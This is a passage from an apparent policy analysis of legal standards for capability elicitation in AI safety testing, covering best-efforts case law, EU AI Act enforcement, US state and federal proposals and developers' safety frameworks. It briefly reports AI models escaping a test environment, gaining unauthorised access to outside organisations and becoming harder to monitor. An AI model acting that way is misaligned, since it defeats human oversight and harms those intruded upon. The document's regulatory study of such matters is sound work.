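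HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012) describes a case in which a promise to use best endeavours required a company to act at a loss. In 2005 Blackpool Airport agreed to use its best endeavours to promote the airline Jet2's low-cost services for 15 years. It handled early and late flights for more than four years, then gave a week's notice that it would accept no more flights scheduled outside normal opening hours. Two of the three judges found the airport in breach. They held that it could not refuse the flights simply because they lost it money, since Jet2's business depended on them. But they saw some force in the argument that the airport could stop if Jet2 had no prospect of ever making a profit there. The third judge thought the promise too vague to enforce, because nobody could say where its limits lay.

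The trial judge in the dispute also thought that the more control a party has over the outcome, the harder it is for that party to plead its own commercial interests. An AI developer has almost complete control over how much staff time and computation it devotes to elicitation. One appeal judge thought that a party that changes an established practice should have to justify the change. On that view, a developer would have to explain why it stopped using a method it had applied to its previous model.

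The leading New York case on best efforts is *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (Friendly, 1979). Falstaff bought the Ballantine brands for $4 million plus 50 cents for each barrel sold over the next six years, and promised to use its best efforts to maintain a high volume of sales. After taking control of Falstaff, a new investor cut Ballantine's advertising budget from $1 million a year to $115,000 and closed distribution centres. Ballantine's sales fell by 63% between 1974 and 1977, while Falstaff recovered financially.

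The court held that Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself but could not put profit first without fairly considering the effect on Ballantine's sales. The claimant only had to show that Falstaff did not care about sales volume, not list the steps it should have taken. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant to help sales without financial disaster.

If this approach were applied to elicitation, a critic would not have to design a better test. If the critic showed that a company was content with a low score, the company might then have to prove that it had no affordable way to elicit more capability.

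A promise of "all reasonable efforts" can also be demanding in New York. Friendly describes a 1968 case in which a hotel made this promise to a garage that parked its guests' cars, then closed because of heavy losses. New York's highest court overturned a judgment for the hotel and treated the extent of its promise as a question of fact.

Even so, Friendly called New York law on best efforts "far from clear". Norton Rose Fulbright's *Commercial Division Update* reports that the state's courts still disagree about whether they can enforce a best-efforts clause that has no objective criteria. The same question would arise if a developer promised "best efforts" in elicitation without naming a token budget or a set of methods.

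### When a whole industry lags

*The Tj Hooper* (Hand, 1932), a US federal appeals court ruling on two tugboats, is the classic answer to a developer that defends a weak test by pointing out that most of its competitors run the same one. In March 1928 the tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast warnings by radio, and four other tows took shelter, at least three of them after receiving a forecast. The radios on the two tugs were the masters' private property and did not work.

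Only one company in the coastal trade regularly supplied its tugs with radios. Hand nevertheless held the owner of the tugs in this case liable, because an adequate radio was cheap, fairly reliable and a great protection to the barges. He wrote that common practice is usually good evidence of reasonable care, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts ultimately decide what care is required.

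Hand did not strictly need to go that far, because the industry had no settled practice that the owner could cite in his defence. Only some tugs had radios, and in such a case he was willing to say that those who thought the device necessary were right.

*The T.J. Hooper* concerned liability for an actual loss, whereas a developer can breach the Code without harming anyone. The ruling still supports the Code's decision to define the state of the art as more than what developers agree on. If the Code required only best practice, a small group of companies could protect one another by all omitting the same precaution.

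### An invented case: the skipped fine-tuning method

Suppose eight developers fall under the Code. Before testing, two of them fine-tune their models on sample hacking tasks, a method that raised a model's score by 12 percentage points in one published paper. A third developer has read the paper and knows its rivals use the method, but skips it to save three weeks. Its model scores 32% on 100 tasks. The developer's risk tier is 50%, and a safety margin of ten points lowers the limit to 40%. If the method worked equally well on this model, it would score 44%, above the limit.

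The table applies each standard to these facts as though it governed the case.

| Standard | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | No breach | Two users and one paper do not make a majority view |
| State of the art, with cost and risk (GDPR) | Breach, unless the cost is out of proportion | The method is available and three weeks is a modest price for a severe risk |
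| State of science and technology | Breach | The latest knowledge includes the paper |
| Best practice (Code) | Probably no breach | Most developers have not accepted the method as best |
| State of the art (Code) | Arguable either way | The evidence is promising but thin |
| Reasonable endeavours (England) | Probably no breach | The rest of the developer's elicitation may be one reasonable course |
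| Best endeavours or best efforts | Probably a breach | The developer could afford the method and chose not to try it |
| Negligence, following *The T.J. Hooper* | Possible liability | Some companies take the precaution, but a victim would have to show that its absence caused the harm |

If the developer had signed the Code, only the Code's state-of-the-art standard would apply to its elicitation. The best argument for a breach is that the developer knew of a method that might have changed its decision and had no technical reason to leave it out. Two competitors had shown that the method was practical, and Appendix 3.2 gives fine-tuning as an example of elicitation. The appendix makes no exception for testing that would delay a release. Hand's reasoning about the radios also supports finding a breach, since some companies had already thought the precaution necessary.

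The best argument against a breach is that one paper about a different model does not establish the forefront of a field. Two rivals may have adopted the method because it suits their own models. Appendix 3.2 does not require fine-tuning, and some of the extra 12 points might reflect skills that the fine-tuning taught. The developer might also have elicited just as much by other means, such as a larger token budget or a better scaffold than its rivals used.

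On these facts the case for a breach looks stronger, mainly because the developer never found out whether the method would help. Its position would be considerably better if it had tried the method and recorded no gain, but a quick trial would not be enough. On 20 tasks, a gain of 12 points is two or three extra successes, which chance could easily produce or hide. The developer would need to run the method on most of its 100 tasks, probably with several attempts at each, which would use up much of the time it had hoped to save.

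## How is the EU duty enforced?

The European Commission enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models through the AI Office, and has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026. By early December it had formally questioned developers but had not announced a fine or an evaluation of its own. No published account of its questions mentions elicitation.

### The Commission's powers

Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission request information and documents. According to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*, this covers all the documentation a developer drew up under Article 53 and under Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate systemic-risk models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that a company can be fined just for refusing a request. The AI Office could use Article 91 to ask for token budgets, scaffolds and records of individual attempts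 without running any tests itself.

Article 92 allows the Office to run its own tests of a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can test a model to check compliance only if the information from Article 91 is insufficient. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks in the EU, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of independent experts that advises the Office. Before asking for access, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal testing.

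Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. This would presumably include a helpful-only version if staff have one, and the Office could fine-tune the model if it had the weights. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also specify a minimum speed and throughput, which is useful because a slow connection can cut a long test short, just as a token cap does.

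Under Article 93 the Commission can require corrective measures or restrict a model's access to the market. It can also make a company's commitments binding. In an elicitation case, the obvious commitment would be to repeat the test with better methods.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For companies with turnover above €500 million, the maximum is the 3%, or about 11 days' revenue, so an order to keep a leading model off the market could easily cost them more than the fine.

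The Commission can use its other powers before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. If it then reaches preliminary findings against a company, it must allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures even before opening proceedings, based on a prima facie finding of a breach.

The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. Signatories must keep their evaluation records for at least ten years, so the evidence should normally still exist.

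### The requests so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mätzler reports that developers with systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55.

The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests. She said others had not received one because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission.

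Virkkunen described questions about how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety advice and how they monitor use after release. The Office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The question about outside evaluators is the most relevant to elicitation, since an evaluator with little access to a model cannot elicit its capabilities well. The Article 55 questions may have asked more about elicitation, but their wording is not public.

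The next requests followed incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

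The Commission has since asked how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and how the two companies changed their risk assessments in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

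The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) therefore treats the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports that legal experts question how far the Commission's powers extend.

The exemption should matter less for elicitation, because a company that sells a systemic-risk model must have evaluated it and could not easily describe the test that justified the release as mere research. This is less clear for a model that only the company's own staff use.

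Pressure over these incidents could also weaken elicitation. A developer that fears another escape may remove internet access from its hacking tests. Its scores may then understate what the model can do with the tools its customers have. Appendix 3.2 of the Code would still require the test to match the model's expected use, so the developer would have to build a realistic closed network, which is harder than disconnecting the model.

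### Signatories and non-signatories

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has also signed, but only the Safety and Security chapter. Not all 21 signatories have accepted the duty on elicitation, because that chapter is optional for companies that neither have nor plan a systemic-risk model, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

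Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have declined to sign the Code, according to Wikipedia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, objected that the Code creates legal uncertainty and contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

A company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act by other means. Neither the Act nor the FAQ contains a template for elicitation. The safest approach would probably be to explain, for each duty in Appendix 3.2, what the company did instead and why it was at least as effective.

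It could also argue, along Kaplan's lines, that the Code added a duty the Act never mentions. The AI Office would probably answer that the Act's own "state of the art" standard already covers elicitation. Most leading American developers have accepted the Code, which would help the Office by making the duty look like normal industry practice.

Even against a signatory, the Office would still have to connect a failure under Appendix 3.2 of the Code to Article 55, because fines punish breaches of the Act. But a signatory has accepted the Code's account of good testing, so it would find that account awkward to dispute. In return for signing, signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

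### Building the capacity to judge tests

The AI Office needs people who can tell good elicitation from bad. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. In a study described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

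The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. His work includes supporting model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Scientific Panel adds 60 part-time experts who can advise on evaluation methods. The European Commission's list of panel members includes Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the Safety and Security chapter.

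According to the Commission's page on the Code, signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could be a good place to agree on, for example, a minimum token budget for hacking tests. But its members are the companies that would have to pay for those tests, so the Office would need its own view of what is adequate.

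Much of the Office's recent work concerns outside evaluators, whom the Code requires in most cases. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, the Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, says evaluators should have domain expertise and evaluation skills and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A high score under the proposal would not guarantee good elicitation, since a well-qualified evaluator can still have too little time or access.

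The Commission may find few experts who are both independent and experienced enough for its own evaluations. When it appoints experts, it must take into account any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The people who know most about eliciting the latest models have often learned it by working for the companies that make them. The rule does not automatically exclude them, and the Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

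A second workshop, planned for January 2027, will discuss embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether evaluators should see models that the company uses only internally, how they could widen an assessment once it has begun, and who would settle disputes about its scope. An embedded evaluator could be present when a team decides to stop a test and ask for another run while the set-up still exists.

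*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. This would go further than the workshop's approach, which uses independent experts as evaluators. Article 92 provides access to a particular model for a stated purpose, so a permanent EU team would probably need the company's consent or a change in the law.

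### What the Office would have to prove

The invented company's model solved 30 of 100 hacking tasks, with 12 refusals and 25 attempts that ran out of tokens. The company's risk tier was 50%. To fine the company for inadequate elicitation, the Office would first have to establish what the state of the art was at the time of the test. It could cite published research, technical guidelines and the methods that other developers describe in their Model Reports.

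Rivals' reports may be the best evidence, but they are awkward to use. The company under investigation is entitled to see the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with business secrets removed. Full versions normally go only to a few named outside lawyers and experts, so the company's own engineers might never see the details of the method they supposedly should have used. Public evidence is easier to defend, which gives the Office a reason to encourage publication of elicitation methods.

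The Office would then have to show that the company's test fell short. The refusals and the token cap are already in the company's own records. If the company argued that better conditions would have made no difference, the Office could use Article 92 to rerun the 37 affected tasks with a larger budget and a helpful-only model. If the model solved 25 of them, its score would rise to 55%, above the tier. The rerun would have to use the same version of the model, and methods available at the time of the original test.

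The duty concerns techniques, so the company could still be in breach even if the rerun produced only 31%. But the Commission would probably find it hard to justify a large fine for a mistake that didn't affect the result.

Article 101 also limits fines to intentional or negligent breaches. A message in which a manager refuses a larger testing budget because the model's score might rise would prove that the breach was intentional. More often, the Office would find from the records that nobody had considered a larger budget, and it would have to argue that a careful developer would have done so.

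It would be much easier to prove that a company had misled the Office. If the company reported a budget of 50 million tokens and its logs showed 2 million, the Commission could fine it for the false answer without defining the state of the art. Detailed questions about elicitation are therefore useful even if the Office is not yet ready to judge the answers, because answering them commits companies to a specific account of what they did.

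### The choices behind a score

Martino Lena argues in a November 2026 Tech Policy Press essay that access and documents are not enough. A safety result depends on judgements about what counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, and developers can present these judgements as technical facts. The Code specifies where companies should disclose information but leaves them much discretion over what is relevant and how fully to justify it.

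Martino Lena's clearest example is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model was able but unwilling to comply. She considers this defensible and notes that OpenAI disclosed it, but she objects that the card does not say that this was a choice to risk overstating a capability rather than missing one.

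In the invented hacking test, counting the 12 refusals as successes would raise the score from 30% to 42%, above the 40% limit that a ten-point safety margin would set.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. Companies would record what they decided at each point and on what principle. The list would leave the decisions to the companies, but the Office could compare their answers and question any company that stood out.

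She somewhat overstates how little the Office can see, since signatories' Model Reports and records already cover elicitation and key decisions. The Office can ask for those records, but it has to know which decisions to ask about, and each company may describe them differently. A common list would help with both problems. If four developers ran hacking tests to 50 million tokens and a fifth stopped at 2 million, the difference would be obvious, though the Office would still need a test to find out whether it mattered.

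In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results itself. This would cost more than a list, but it would catch a company that described its choices honestly and still elicited its model's capabilities badly.

### Cost and confidentiality

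Developers have practical reasons to resist closer checks. Long tests use computing power and staff that could otherwise go into products, and an evaluation by the Commission adds to the expense. The European Commission's regulation can require a company to supply enough throughput for a proper test but does not provide for reimbursement. The company's best argument against a request is proportionality, since the access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. For example, the AI Office would find it hard to justify requesting the weights if it only wanted to know whether a larger token budget raised the score.

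Confidentiality is the more serious concern. Model weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and a detailed record of how to elicit help with a biological weapon would itself be dangerous. The regulation requires outside experts to keep what they learn confidential and to maintain security protocols. The Commission must assess those protocols before it appoints the experts. A company can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or expertise.

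The hardest conflict is over logging. The Commission can require a company to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require it. Otherwise the company could learn which tasks the Office uses and prepare its next model for them. But the company would also rely on those logs to notice that someone had copied its weights, so its case for keeping some logging on gets stronger as the Office requests more access.

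## What do other governments and international commitments ask for?

Outside the EU, governments have mostly left developers to decide how hard to elicit their models' capabilities. The EU Code sets a testing standard for its signatories, while California and New York require each large developer to publish and follow its own standard. Some governments and companies have also signed pledges, which carry no penalty for breaking them.

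### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempts those trained with less, however capable they are, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). This threshold is ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The main testing duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

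These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including how it sets capability thresholds, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of these. A developer could give its model one attempt per task on a small token budget and still comply, if its framework describes doing so.

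The framework must also cover how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". These could include published guidance on elicitation, such as guidance from the US standards agency NIST. But the Act does not name any guideline, and developers must only describe their approach to such standards, not meet a particular one.

The word "elicit" appears only in the definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to the state. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as an incident, but not if it does so in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

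When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of third-party involvement. These summaries do not have to explain how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, whereas an EU Model Report must.

A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

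### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text from the New York State Senate (2026) copies much of California's law, including its computation and revenue thresholds, its ban on misleading statements and its single use of the word "elicit".

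New York asks for a little more detail than California. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, so a promise of "appropriate" capability tests might satisfy California's law but not New York's. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The more important difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could probably require developers to publish their token budgets, scaffolds and whether they tested a helpful-only model. It is less clear whether it could set a minimum level of elicitation, because the Act contains no testing standard for such a rule to implement.

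The version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate their tests. The final version dropped that duty.

New York has begun building the capacity to enforce its RAISE Act. Its Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a dedicated AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week earlier, Governor Hochul had launched a centre to run independent safety tests on frontier models, as PYMNTS's *New York Launches AI Safety Center Ahead of RAISE Act Deadline* (2026) reports. The Act gives the centre no right of access to any model, so the centre may have to rely on what developers agree to provide.

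Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the framework and audit duties. The audit covers compliance, so if a framework allowed a cap of 2 million tokens and the logs showed that the developer used that cap, the auditor could report full compliance even if a quarter of the attempts had run out of tokens.

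### How a company's own wording becomes enforceable

Under these laws, a sentence that a company wrote voluntarily can become the basis for a penalty, but how much an attorney general can enforce depends on how precise the sentence is. Suppose the company in the invented hacking test, which capped each attempt at 2 million tokens, had made one of these promises in its framework:

- **"We test a helpful-only version with at least 10 million tokens per attempt."** The company's own logs would prove the violation.
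- **"We use state-of-the-art elicitation."** The attorney general would have to establish what the state of the art was, much as the AI Office would.
- **"We elicit capabilities as appropriate."** The company could defend almost any test.

The laws therefore give a company's lawyers a reason to remove the numbers from its framework. A company can also lower its standard without anyone's approval. It must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, so it could finish a test under the weaker standard before the public learned of the change.

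The ban on misleading statements partly makes up for this, because it applies however vague the framework is. If the company wrote in its system card that it had "fully elicited" the model's hacking ability, the 37 refusals and unfinished attempts would be strong evidence against that claim. The company could reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith, but this would not be very convincing if its testers had warned managers about the token cap.

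Those testers may be the only people who know. California protects employees responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the Attorney General.

A $1 million penalty under the state laws is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one, while the maximum under the EU's AI Act is at least 3% of turnover. The state total could be higher if a company uses the same inadequate method in several tests, because the laws do not explain how to count violations in that case.

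### The federal bills of 2026

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let a regulator set standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four colleagues, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). They had developed it as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

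The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an under secretary at the Department of Commerce to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and for outside assessments. Its provisions on frameworks, assessments and evaluators contain no elicitation standard, but either set of requirements could include one.

Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois. The largest, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". This organization would judge whether the company's framework and risk management were adequate, and report at least every six months. In the invented hacking test, a compliance auditor would check whether the company had stayed within its token cap, while a verifier could object that the cap was too low.

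To get a licence, a verifier would have to submit its proposed benchmarks and methods and explain how it would update them. It could lose the licence if new technology made those methods obsolete. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility suits elicitation because the token budget needed to do it adequately keeps changing. But the bill's value for elicitation would therefore depend almost entirely on the Commerce Department's rules and its choice of verifiers.

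The developer would choose and pay its verifier, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill tries to offset this by letting the department revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. A verifier that accepted a weak test would therefore risk losing its licence. But the bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

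The department could order extra assessments to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. It could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a violation would count separately.

Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department, which would then need a federal court's permission to block the model.

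The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and, as Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, would never allow the department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In the cheapest audit of elicitation, the evaluator would probably accept the developer's own scores or rerun its tests on a small budget. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's policy proposals, had called for "at least one qualified independent evaluator", but the leaked draft assigns nobody to decide who is qualified.

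Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. Both would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would create a federal duty for developers to comply with their own frameworks, replacing the state versions. Its ban on inaccurate statements would be narrower than California's, because it covers only what a developer knowingly states in its report on a model.

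Neither text was law in early December 2026. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had pushed for a committee vote in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of the AI bills that cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Anthropic's text was still a discussion draft when it leaked, and the company has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

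### The Seoul and Paris pledges

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, set thresholds for intolerable risk and publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also agreed to consider internal and outside evaluations where appropriate, but the commitments do not mention elicitation.

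Many signatories did not fully keep the promise to publish. METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so at least eight of the 20 signatories had none. Most of the twelve included a commitment on elicitation, which is more than the pledge required.

The Seoul pledge probably had more influence through the laws that followed. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The law made the practice compulsory for large developers but, like the voluntary version, set no standard for elicitation.

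Nine governments and nine companies signed a further pledge in Paris on 9 November 2026. The governments include France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and the companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The signatories do not include the governments of the United States, China and South Korea, or the companies Google, Meta and xAI.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and methods "that keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities". The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format, so that readers can compare them. The declaration does not mention elicitation, but readers could hardly compare the findings unless the format covered details such as the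 number of attempts and the token budget behind each score.

The developers' promise to support outside evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A developer that gives evaluators a few days of access before release could therefore argue that it already complies. The declaration sets no deadline for the common standards and no penalty for ignoring them.

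### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on operators of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computation. They must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the science ministry. The Act does not set an elicitation standard, but the ministry could set one, because the Act lets it specify how operators should carry out these duties.

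China's 2024 security standard for generative AI services contains numerical tests, but mostly for purposes other than eliciting capabilities. For example, a model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. A model could pass this test and still have a dangerous ability that a helpful-only version would reveal.

The table compares these instruments with the EU Code.

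| Instrument | Legal force | Words on elicitation | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance with a binding law | "At least state-of-the-art" techniques | AI Office, and outside evaluators in most cases |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No standard; "elicit" appears only in the definition of an incident | Attorney General |
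| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Same as California | Attorney General and a new state office |
| Illinois's law | Binding from January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Broadly follows the California and New York model | Yearly compliance auditor and Attorney General |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill pending in committee | No standard; regulator would set minimum requirements for assessments | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department |
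| Anthropic's draft | Discussion draft | No standards for evaluators | Evaluators that certify themselves |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Non-binding | None | No designated body |
| Paris declaration (2026) | Non-binding | None, but promises common evaluation standards | No designated body |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding since January 2026 | None in the Act | Science ministry |
| China's 2024 standard | Technical standard that regulators use when approving public services | None; the tests reward refusals | The provider or an assessor it hires, then the regulator |

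## What have developers promised about elicitation, and how have the promises changed?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first developers to release detailed safety frameworks, according to METR. The original versions, published between September 2023 and May 2024, contained numbers that an outsider could have held the companies to, such as a share of computing power for elicitation or an interval between tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI removed such numbers in 2025, and Anthropic removed them in stages between October 2024 and February 2026. Of the three frameworks, OpenAI's now has the most specific clause on elicitation, and Anthropic's has none. The wording matters more than it did at first because California can now penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework.

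### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's earliest rules said it was to use 1% of compute for elicitation, keep a sixfold buffer below each threshold and repeat its full tests every three months.

The buffer was a safety margin measured in effective compute, which combines computing power with model size, data and better algorithms. A test with a sixfold buffer should give a warning while a model would still need six times its current effective compute to reach the threshold.

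The 1% rule was easy to check and potentially generous. Suppose it referred to training computation, and that a model took 10²⁶ operations to train. The company would then have 10²⁴ operations for elicitation. If the model needs 10¹² operations to process a token, that is enough for a trillion tokens, whereas 100 hacking tasks at 50 million tokens each need only 5 billion. The company could use much of the rest for fine-tuning. But the rule measured the amount of computation used, and a team can use a great deal of computation on a poor scaffold.

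Version 2.0, from October 2024, replaced the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer with more general requirements. Anthropic had to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. It explained that specific methods can become outdated, and that the science of evaluation was too immature for it to specify how large a buffer should be.

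Anthropic had also struggled to follow its first policy. In its log of updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late, which gave its teams time to improve their elicitation. Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the team had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer and relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. It extended the interval between full tests to six months so that teams would not have to rush.

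The late tests are a fair argument for a longer interval. The missing techniques are an argument for stricter rules, since they were well known and took little effort to use, and a more specific rule would probably have caught the omission.

The resulting clause, which METR quotes from version 2.2 of the policy, required researchers to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model even with "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". They had to test versions without safety training, because an attacker might get around the safeguards or steal the weights. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, further fine-tuning and expert prompting.

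A full assessment was due after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could order one sooner. Version 2.0 also introduced internal critique and outside expert input, but the board no longer approved specific tests in advance.

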